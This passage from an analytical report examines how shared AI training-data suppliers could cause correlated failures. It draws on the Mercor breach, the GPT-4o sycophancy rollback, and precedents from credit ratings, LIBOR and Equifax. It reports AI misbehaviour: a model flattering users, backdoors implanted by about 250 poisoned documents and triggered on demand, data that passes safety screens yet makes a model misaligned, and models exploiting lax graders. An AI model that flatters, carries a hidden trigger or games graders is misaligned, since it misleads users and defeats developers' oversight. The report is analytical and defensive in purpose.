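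OpenAI's release tests also failed to catch sycophancy in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The usual tests and a trial with some users had given good results, although a few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The ratings came from OpenAI's own users, but a model trained on a supplier's biased data would have gone through the same tests.

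Users noticed the flattery quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversation. They would be much slower to notice that a model had learned from one firm's lawyers to leave out a caveat about liability, and comparing it with a second model that had learned from the same lawyers would not help.

### The 2026 breach at Mercor

Mercor is the largest supplier known to have suffered a serious break-in, and the attack began with a tool that Mercor did not make. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI models from different companies. Its makers ran a security scanner called Trivy before each release but had not locked it to a specific version. Hackers compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the compromised version ran inside their release system, where it could read the credentials needed to publish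 new versions of the library.

On March 24, 2026, the attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attack was a common-cause failure in its own right because the same malicious code exposed every company that installed it.

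An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These figures come from the hackers and from court filings.

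Mercor (2026) announced on June 25 that it had completed its investigation and that sensitive information was affected for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to one lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were affected. The two accounts are compatible, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

The customers' losses are harder to establish. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed datasets and details of secret AI projects. The Next Web, relying largely on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have revealed how several labs select data, instruct workers and plan their training. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

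#### How the customers reacted

Meta stopped its projects with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its work. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Bindley (2026) in *USA*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal report. Google was reportedly assessing the damage.

Accounts of what Meta did next conflict. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has permanently ended its relationship with Mercor, and the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) says the breach "cost it Meta". But Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. These accounts can all be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

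A serious security failure did little to reduce Mercor's reach. In July, its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation the previous October.

#### The lawsuits

Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1, and by April 22 the company faced at least seven proposed class actions. One plaintiff, Lisa Gill, alleges that it did not encrypt sensitive data or require a second proof of identity at login. ComplianceHub, a site for compliance professionals, describes a broader suit in Texas that also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a start-up through which LiteLLM obtained its security certificates. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports.

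The Texas suit also alleges that Mercor required contractors to run monitoring software that took random screenshots, capturing other companies' source code, medical information and lawyers' confidential messages. The plaintiffs say Mercor then gave this material to as many as ten unnamed AI developers for training. If so, one supplier's misconduct put data that should never have been used into several developers' models. This would be a legal and privacy problem, but would not necessarily make the models give wrong answers. Mercor strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits, and the claims were unproven when ComplianceHub described the cases.

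#### Stolen data and altered data

Mercor, the press and the plaintiffs have described someone copying data, but none of them reports that anyone altered it. A loss of confidentiality doesn't by itself change any model's answers. However, Mercor's public statements don't mention any check for altered training data, so they don't rule out tampering.

To change what customers' models learn, an intruder would need permission to edit files, not just read them, and would have to make the edits before the customer received the data. Customers who keep the work on their own platforms are partly protected against this too. But the changes could be very small. A few hundred altered documents would fit in a few megabytes, about a millionth of the data Lapsus$ said it took.

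### How few poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of training examples to change a model's behavior. Researchers once assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a dataset, for example, would have to write ten times as much if the dataset grew tenfold.

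In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens of text. They added documents that taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger made a model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

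The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. This result is more relevant to data suppliers, who mostly sell post-training material. It suggests that a developer cannot make poisoned data safe just by mixing it with a large amount of good data. The danger also increases when developers buy from many firms. If ten developers all buy from the same 100 small suppliers, an intruder at any one supplier might be able to put a backdoor into all ten models.

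A backdoor would hardly show up in the usual measures of correlated failure, because the affected models would behave normally on a test without the trigger and their errors would not overlap any more than usual. But all of them would fail whenever the attacker used the trigger, and the attacker could time this to do the most harm.

Making a model produce gibberish in an experiment is far from attacking a commercial product. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and more complicated behaviors might require more examples. The study's largest training corpus was about a fortieth of the size that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5's, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past a supplier's reviewers and a buyer's filters. The backdoor would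 then have to survive a commercial developer's full post-training.

### Why many faults never reach a finished model

#### Trial runs and filters

Large Chinese developers run trials in which they train a model with and without a supplier's data. These trials expose useless data but are poor at finding a narrow fault. If a test of 2,000 questions includes two on the affected subject, the fault can lower the score by at most two questions, and the scores from two training runs on identical data can easily differ by more than that.

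Developers also remove duplicates, discard tasks that no model can pass, and use AI models to look for suspicious examples. These filters find faults that are visible in individual examples, such as a garbled answer or a grader that crashes. They can miss a mild shared taste, because each choice looks reasonable on its own. They can also miss sabotage. Researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

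Several buyers are more likely than one to catch a fault in a dataset if they inspect it independently, using different methods. If each of four such buyers has an even chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all four miss it is only 6%. If they all use the same filter, that chance could be as high as 50%. A buyer who finds a fault may also discard the data without telling its competitors, which leaves the other three no safer.

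#### Dilution

Other training data can correct an ordinary mistake. If one supplier's dataset gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical, the right one probably appears many times in the model's web training data. Other data is less likely to correct mistakes in new or specialized knowledge, which is what developers pay experts to provide. It can't correct a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere else, because no clean example trains the model to respond to the trigger normally.

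Mixing in other training tasks also does little to offset a faulty grader. The developer's other tasks correct a shortcut only if they penalize it, and even then the model can learn to avoid the shortcut on those tasks and still take it where the grader is weak.

#### Different base models

Developers start from different base models (the models that pretraining produces), which blocks at least one unusual kind of fault. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, that copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the lists never mentioned owls. Other traits also passed through the numbers, including a tendency to give harmful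 answers.

The transfer mostly failed when the second model had a different base model from the first. The hidden signal seems to consist of small statistical patterns that affect only models with nearly the same internal starting point. A supplier that sold machine-written data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore be unlikely to pass on its model's hidden traits to all three. The risk is greater for the many smaller companies that build products on the same open model, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

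Using different base models does not protect against faults in what the data openly teaches, because any capable model can learn a wrong formula from an answer key. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, models from separate pretraining runs failed on much the same prompts when they shared safety examples, so separate pretraining is only a partial defense.

### Documented cases

Neither the benchmark audits nor the Mercor breach is a documented case of a commercial supplier's fault reaching several developers' finished models. SWE-Bench Pro comes closest because a commercial supplier, Scale AI, made it, about 30% of its tasks were broken, and OpenAI had recommended it to the whole industry. But developers used it to test their models, and OpenAI's audit does not establish that any of them trained on it.

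There is better evidence that the same material can leave traces in several developers' models. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID. All three had evidently trained on some of the same few hundred problems, and they could reproduce parts of them despite the developers' filters and the enormous amount of other text in the training data.

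That material came from public code, which many websites copy, so the models had probably seen it repeatedly. Models might retain less of a supplier's private dataset. Outsiders would also find it much harder to detect, because OpenAI could recognize the fixes only by comparing them with published originals. A developer that discovers a supplier's error in its own model can correct it without telling anyone, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

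## Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent

Before 2008, the credit rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch gave their top grade to trillions of dollars of securities made from American mortgages. Between mid-2007 and mid-2009, they downgraded a large part of these securities. This is a well-documented case of a few suppliers making the same mistake for nearly all their users at once, a kind of failure that nobody has yet confirmed in AI.

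### What a rating is, and who had to use one

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond is to repay its buyers. The grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB, and anything below BBB− is speculative, or junk. Moody's, which writes the top grade as Aaa, expected buyers of bonds with that grade to lose less than $16 per $1 million over five years, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

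John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909, and by 2000 mergers had left three major agencies. Regulation helped keep them dominant. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began basing brokers' capital requirements on the ratings of the bonds they held. It counted only ratings from agencies it recognized, at first these three, because it feared that brokers would favor agencies with inflated grades. To be recognized, a new agency had to show that the main users of ratings already considered it credible, which is difficult for an agency whose ratings don't count toward capital requirements.

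Many institutions had little choice about using ratings. A bank needed five times as much capital to hold a BBB mortgage security as an AAA one. Pension funds could buy only such securities rated A or higher, and money market funds could generally buy only those with high ratings from two recognized agencies. Private contracts also imposed rating requirements. In a 2004 survey, 87% of responding organizations with debt said they had been obliged to keep a specified rating.

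By 2007, Moody's and S&P each rated more than 90% of new mortgage securities, and Fitch rated about 40% (most securities had several ratings). An error by either Moody's or S&P could therefore affect almost the whole market. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for data suppliers, which is the share of AI models that depend on each one.

### How safety came to depend on defaults not coinciding

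To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, known as tranches. The bottom layer absorbed the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after those below it were worthless. In a typical security, the top 80% was rated AAA. Banks then bought the BBB layers of many such securities, pooled them and divided the pool into new layers to make a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). About three-quarters of a typical CDO was rated AAA, although everything in it was rated BBB.

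*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show how correlated defaults affect securities built from pooled debt. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells a junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time. If they always coincide, it fails 10% of the time, as often as a single bond.

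Between those extremes, the formula for the joint failure of two models also applies to the two bonds. The senior claim fails with probability 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between defaults. A correlation of 0.2 raises that probability to 2.8%, almost three times the 1% that an agency would calculate if it assumed independence. The pool's average losses are the same at any correlation.

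Anyone who trusts an answer because two AI models agree on it is in the same position as the owner of the senior claim. The agreement protects them only to the extent that the models make different errors.

Cutting a pool into layers twice makes the resulting securities much more sensitive to wrong assumptions. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between bonds in the same pool was 0.20. They then built a second security from the middle layers of all 40 pools. The table shows the grade that two of the layers would deserve if one assumption were wrong.

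| What turns out to be true | Top layer of one pool | Middle layer of the second security |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability of 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default probability of 10% | A range | Below the rating scale |
| Correlation of 0.40 | A range | B range (junk) |
| Correlation of 0.60 | BBB range | C (deep junk) |

The simulation understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that defaults in one pool are unrelated to defaults in the others. The agencies thought that if one mortgage security failed, a second had only a very small chance of failing at the same time, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. But the real pools all depended on American house prices, so the securities failed together when prices fell across the country.

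The agencies had little practice at judging whether many borrowers would default at the same time. An analyst doesn't need to judge this to rate one company's bond, but a CDO's rating depends on it.

### How the ratings failed

In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to $869 billion of mortgage securities and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the commission's chairman (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). A downgrade is a change of opinion, not a loss. By the time of the commission's staff report, just under 10% of the mortgage securities issued in 2006 with an Aaa grade had missed a promised payment, compared with about 80% of the Aaa layers of that year's CDOs. The agencies had been too optimistic about both, but the second round of layering made a serious error almost total, as in the simulation.

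The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that actually received the grade. On average, the agency added 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of its adjustments were upward. The largest additions went to the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model shares, where 42.6% qualified under the model and 69.4% received AAA. The agency added almost nothing to the fifth with the highest model shares.

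An adjustment can be reasonable, since a model may leave out something that an analyst knows. But Griffin and Tang could not explain these adjustments by the manager's experience, insurance or other protections. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more later, a result that the 2012 published version of the study reports as well. The agency also applied a looser standard for defaults than the one it published. If it had followed both its model and its published standard, the AAA layers would have been rated BBB on average.

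In 2008 the Financial Times revealed that Moody's had also made a computer modeling error in its ratings of constant proportion debt obligations, a type of CDO that relies heavily on borrowed money. S&P made a limited admission of a computer error in five such deals. Griffin and Tang mention both in a footnote. Of everything that went wrong, these errors are closest to a bad answer key, because one mistake in the code can distort every rating that depends on it. But these products were not among the 916 CDOs, so the errors can't account for the mortgage downgrades.

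### Four causes

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies" (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2011, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*). This conclusion does not establish why the ratings were wrong, and the usual explanations have different implications for data suppliers.

Most critics begin with how the agencies are paid. Until the 1970s investors bought ratings by subscription, but since then the issuer of a bond has chosen the agency and paid it. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, and most of the increase came from rating complex products. By 2006 these ratings brought in 44% of Moody's revenue.

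Yet companies also pay for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings fell far less. Even in the recession of 2000 to 2002, the average revision to a corporate rating was a cut of 1.8 steps. Moody's average downgrade of layered securities was 4.7 steps in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Payment by issuers alone therefore cannot have caused the larger downgrades. Layered securities differed in that a bank could redesign them until they earned the grade it wanted. Griffin and Tang report that banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating.

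A bank that disliked an agency's rating could also pay a small fee and go to another agency, a practice known as rating shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA layers of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, which suggests that shopping was not the whole problem. If it had been, a second rating should have been a good sign, because it would mean that the bank had not needed to hide a harsher opinion. The two agencies often disagreed about how strongly defaults would coincide, and even about the quality of the underlying assets. Still, they typically gave AAA grades to layers of identical size, and each made upward adjustments when its rival's assumptions were more lenient.

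Correlated failures do not always come from shared components. The credit rating agencies made different assumptions, but competition for the same customers still brought their ratings together. Investors paid extra for a second rating that gave them little protection.

The agencies shared methods and blind spots. Their CDO software used versions of one statistical technique, and subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) were too new to have much of a record. In 2003 Moody's adopted a model for less risky mortgages that simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices broadly rose by about 4% a year. By early 2009 house prices had fallen 31% from their peak. Moody's also set the default rates of the securities inside a CDO according to their existing ratings, so its errors about mortgages carried over into its CDO ratings.

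Rules that required investors to use credit ratings explain more of the damage than the errors in the ratings do. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Mass downgrades like this forced investors to sell assets that had lost investment grade, according to a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. If one fund sells a bond, others can buy it, but when rules push many holders to sell at once, the price collapses and losses grow faster than the number of sellers.

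### Whether investors were fooled

Some evidence suggests that many investors knew better than to trust the ratings, or did not want to know whether they were accurate. Economists told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that foreign buyers wanted debt almost as safe as US government bonds with a slightly higher return. For a fund manager who had to satisfy a rule and meet a yield target, an AAA rating made a purchase permissible, and its accuracy mattered less. Other investors assessed the risk themselves. PIMCO, one of the largest US investment funds, stopped taking on new CDOs as lending standards fell, and one of its managing directors said publicly that the agencies' methods were not strict enough. In February 2007, an index tied to BBB mortgage securities fell to 67 from a starting value of 100, but Moody's did not downgrade that class in large numbers until October.

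S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody, investors included, had anticipated what was happening, in testimony that Griffin and Tang quote. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that two years earlier a separate Moody's subsidiary had forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007. House prices were only about 4% below their peak when the mass downgrades began in July 2007, and an AAA security should survive a much larger fall.

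The heaviest losses fell on sophisticated investors, which suggests that they did not understand the risk. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS built CDOs and kept many of the top layers, and the insurer AIG guaranteed others using its own models. They probably would not have done so if they had thought the ratings were wrong. Coval and colleagues add that the top layers paid investors far too little for the risk of losing money just when the whole economy was in trouble.

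AIG and the banks trusted their own models, which failed along with the agencies'. Replacing the three agencies' ratings with separate analyses would not have helped buyers if those analyses made the same assumption about house prices. Likewise, five data suppliers whose experts all learned the same mistaken rule would give their customers little more variety than one.

### What the reforms changed

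The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. The SEC must examine the recognized rating agencies every year, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the reports, the latest from April 2026. But the act did little about issuers paying for their ratings, as Banker & Tradesman reported when the Senate subcommittee published its findings.

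European law is meant to help smaller agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the EU market, according to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. If the issuer doesn't hire a smaller agency, it only has to record that decision.

None of this has made the market much less concentrated. S&P has about 50% of EU revenue, Moody's 30% and Fitch 12%, according to ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025). Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,560, nearly twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. In the United States, the three agencies had 96% of all ratings in 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). At the end of 2025, they still had 92.9%.

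Private habit probably explains much of this. Dodd-Frank could change federal rules but not the contracts and investment policies that name particular agencies. A rating is also more useful when everyone else uses the same scale, so investors have a reason to stay with the agencies they know even when no law requires it.

### Ratings and training data compared

The clearest difference is in who pays. The issuer of a bond pays for its rating and wants a high one, while other people bear the loss if the rating is wrong. A developer pays for training data and then has to sell the resulting model, so it has a strong reason to want the data to be right. Benchmarks are an exception, because a supplier that ranks AI models publicly and earns most of its revenue from their developers has a conflict of interest much like a rating agency's. Its customers want high scores, and the public relies on those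 scores.

No law makes a developer buy from Mercor or any other data supplier. Rival developers stopped using Scale AI in 2025 when they no longer trusted it, whereas a money market fund in 2006 could not simply ignore the recognized rating agencies. Developers also don't have to withdraw their models when a supplier's error comes to light, so there is no equivalent of the forced sales that followed the downgrades. Even a widely shared fault in training data should therefore cause harm more slowly.

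Developers can also test the data they buy. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, said that data on individual loans was generally not available to investors. Even with that data, checking the ratings against actual defaults would have taken years. About 0.02% of AAA corporate bonds default each year, according to Fitch's historical figures. An investor tracking 1,000 of them would expect one default in five years, or three if the true risk were three times as high, and chance could easily hide that difference. A developer can read every item in a dataset and ask a model 10,000 questions in a day. These tests may still miss a narrow fault, but the developer can run them without waiting for a recession. People who use the finished model can test its answers but can't inspect the data, so their position is closer to that of the investors.

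The two cases are most alike in that their errors lean toward leniency. Banks could drop a strict rating agency and keep a lenient one, so the agencies' mistakes did not cancel out. Developers do something similar by accident when they discard tasks that no model can pass, which can remove graders that are too strict but leaves the lax ones. Training then favors whatever the lax graders accept, much as banks adjusted their CDOs until the agencies' software approved them. Ordinary mistakes by thousands of contractors don't share a bias in this way.

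The failures in 2008 were simultaneous for reasons that do not clearly apply to AI models. House prices fell across the country, and nearly every mortgage security was exposed to them. Banks had bought many of these securities with borrowed money, so one institution's losses spread to its lenders. AI models that share a supplier's data have no obvious common trigger, unless an attacker has planted one, and a wrong answer from one model does not weaken the others. Investors also received an agency's ratings unchanged, whereas a developer mixes a supplier's data with much other material.

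Correlated failures from shared training data are harder to investigate than those in credit ratings. Ratings and downgrades are on record, so investigators could count how many of the 42,625 mortgage securities that Moody's rated Aaa between 2000 and 2007 were later downgraded. Nobody outside the AI industry could list the models to check for failures linked to a shared data supplier.

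## LIBOR and the 2022 Equifax scoring error as precedents

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates that lenders and traders around the world copied into their contracts. A loan might charge three-month dollar LIBOR plus 2%, so the borrower's payments rose and fell with a rate published in London each working day. Unlike a credit rating, which influenced what investors decided to buy, LIBOR was itself a term of the contract, so any error in the rate changed what people owed. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) puts the financial products affected at hundreds of trillions of dollars, including pensions, mortgages and savings. Most of that is the face value used to calculate interest, which is far more than the money that changes hands.

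### How sixteen estimates became one rate

Every working day, large banks on a panel each estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks by asking for offers and accepting them "in a reasonable market size just prior to 11.00 am", in the wording that Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions* reproduces. They gave a separate estimate for each currency and length of loan. In 2008, sixteen banks submitted estimates for the dollar. For each loan length, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest, and the average of the other eight became that day's dollar LIBOR.

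Traders measure interest rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If one of the eight banks raises its figure by 8 basis points and stays within the group, the average rises by 1 basis point. On a three-month contract for $1 billion, one side then gains $25,000 at the other's expense, because 0.01% of $1 billion is $100,000 a year and the contract runs for a quarter of a year. A trader with $50 billion of such contracts would gain or lose $1.25 million.

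Dropping the extremes limits how far one dishonest bank can move the rate. Suppose the sixteen honest figures run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of one basis point. The table shows what happens if the banks with the lowest figures submit 3.50% instead.

| Banks that submit 3.50% | Published rate | Increase in basis points | Value on a three-month, $1 billion contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.075% | 0 | $0 |
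| 1 | 3.085% | 1 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 3.115% | 4 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 3.1675% | 9.25 | $231,250 |
| 8 | 3.3175% | 24.25 | $606,250 |

If up to four banks submit falsely high figures, the calculation discards all of them. The rate still rises a little, because some high honest figures that would otherwise have been discarded stay in the average. If a fifth bank does the same, a false figure enters the average, and further exaggeration can then raise the rate more. The method therefore protects against a few dishonest banks, but not when much of the panel has the same motive to lie.

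### Manipulation and guesswork

Dishonesty caused one of LIBOR's two failures. Bank traders held contracts tied to the rate, and some asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's figures to raise or lower them. In June 2012, US and British regulators fined Barclays about £290 million. The British regulator had found at least 257 such requests made at the bank between 2005 and 2009, covering LIBOR and its European equivalent, EURIBOR. UBS paid about $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Fines on all the banks totaled roughly $9 billion.

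Regulators also found that Barclays had submitted figures that were too low during the financial crisis. The administrator published each bank's submission the same day, and a high figure suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to that bank. Traders' requests partly cancelled out, since some wanted a higher rate and others a lower one. But in a crisis every bank on the panel had a reason to look healthy, so false figures would tend to be too low, much as workers' shared tastes skew preference data in one direction.

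The other failure would have occurred even if every bank had been honest. After 2008, banks largely stopped making unsecured loans to each other for months at a time, so submitters had few real transactions on which to base their estimates. In July 2017, Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that for one currency and length of loan, a panel of about a dozen banks had made just fifteen transactions of the relevant kind in all of 2016. Submitters with so little data have to guess, and if they all rely on the most convenient guide, the previous day's rate, they will make similar mistakes.

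Experts who write answers for a data supplier face the same difficulty when nobody can yet check the answers. For example, if no court has interpreted a new tax rule, ten honest lawyers working alone may all rely on the same published commentary.

#### From estimates to transactions

The first reforms mainly addressed dishonesty. After a government review in 2012, Britain made manipulating the rate a specific crime, and the administrator began waiting three months before publishing individual banks' figures. International regulators agreed on principles for benchmarks in 2013. These reforms could not revive the lending market, and in 2017 Bailey announced that the authority would stop compelling banks to submit figures after 2021.

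LIBOR's main replacement in the United States is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, which total more than $1 trillion on an ordinary day. To move it, a trader would have to make a great many real loans at bad prices. However, SOFR shows little about what a bank would pay to borrow for three months without collateral, which LIBOR was meant to measure. LIBOR was out of use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

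### What the UK Supreme Court decided

English juries convicted two traders, Tom Hayes in 2015 over LIBOR and Carlo Palombo in 2019 over EURIBOR. Hayes received a 14-year sentence, later reduced to 11, and Palombo received four years. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

Hayes had admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trading, but said he wanted the figures to stay within the range of rates at which the bank could have borrowed. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a bank's figure could not be honest if the bank had considered its commercial advantage at all. That left Hayes with almost no defence. The Supreme Court held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion and that several figures could be legitimate answers, so whether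 a particular figure was the submitter's genuine opinion was a question of fact for the jury. The court found essentially the same error, in a less severe form, in Palombo's trial.

The court held that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not find that he was innocent or that manipulation was lawful, and it did not rule on the regulators' fines against banks. The Serious Fraud Office will not seek a second trial because it decided that one would not be in the public interest (*Response to Supreme Court judgment*, 2025). The office then reviewed the cases of six other people and concluded that the ruling could apply to five of them.

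The decision shows how hard it is to prove bias when more than one answer is acceptable, as often happens in preference data. The LIBOR investigators had messages in which traders wrote down the rates they wanted, but an investigation of preference data may not have similar evidence.

### How Equifax sent out wrong scores

An error at the credit bureau Equifax in 2022 is a closer parallel, because Equifax sold data that lenders used in their own systems. Equifax is one of three national bureaus in the United States that keep records of what people borrow and repay. It uses these records to calculate attributes, such as the age of a person's oldest account or the number of times they applied for credit in the past month. A formula, often one from the company FICO, then turns the attributes into a credit score.

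On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated attributes and scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) finds that the company had put "test code" into the live system. As a result, some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one.

Suppose the fixed date was January 1, 2022. A woman who opened her first account on March 1, 2017 applies for a car loan on April 1, 2022. Her account is 61 months old, but the server calculates its age as 58 months, so she loses the points the formula gives for five years of history. Another applicant applied for four credit cards in March 2022. The server counts only applications from the month before January 1, so it misses all four and gives him too high a score.

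The scoring formulas themselves worked correctly. Equifax also sold attributes separately, and the bureau found that scores other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. A lender that had built its own scoring model could therefore make the same mistake as one that bought a finished score. Something similar might happen if several AI developers with different models and methods all bought the same faulty dataset.

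#### From discovery to disclosure

Equifax opened an investigation on March 22, five days after the server began to return "unexpected score values", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2024). The company partly fixed the error on April 6 and completed the fix on April 8, 17 days after it started investigating.

Lenders received the first notices of the error only about a week before May 27, when National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) broke the story. Equifax (2022) published a statement on August 2, almost four months after the fix. By then many borrowers had signed loan agreements based on wrong scores.

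#### How many people, and by how much

A credit industry source told National Mortgage Professional that about 88% of the mortgage scores from the server were unaffected. Fewer than 9% changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Some lenders had a higher share of wrong scores than average. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and two other members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one big bank had wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points.

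The number of people affected depends on what counts as harm. About four million people had any error in a score or attribute, and they make up the class in a lawsuit against Equifax. More than 600,000 had scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that were off by 25 points or more in either direction, so many may have received scores at least 25 points too high. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), by DiCello Levitt, a law firm for the plaintiffs, describes lowered scores for all four million, but the class also includes people whose scores went up.

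The error affected a great many people, but few of the score changes seem to have altered a lender's decision or done serious harm. A drop of 8 points makes no difference unless it takes someone below a lender's threshold. Equifax initially found that only a small number of people might have received a different decision, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that thousands may have been offered worse terms.

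Using more than one bureau also partly protected some lenders. Mortgage lenders commonly take a score from each of the three bureaus and use the middle one. If a borrower's correct scores are 700, 710 and 720, and Equifax cuts the 710 by 25 points, the middle score falls by only 10. If Equifax's score was already the lowest, the middle score doesn't change. Car and credit card lenders often check only one bureau, which left their customers without this protection.

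#### Penalties and lawsuits

In March 2024, Equifax agreed to pay Pennsylvania $485,000 over an error that lowered the scores of about 51,000 residents, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). In January 2025, it settled with New York for $725,000. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax* reports that more than 77,000 New Yorkers had their scores lowered and that Equifax must now check customers' error reports at least weekly. The federal penalty that month was $15 million, but it also covered failures in how the company handled consumers' disputes, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

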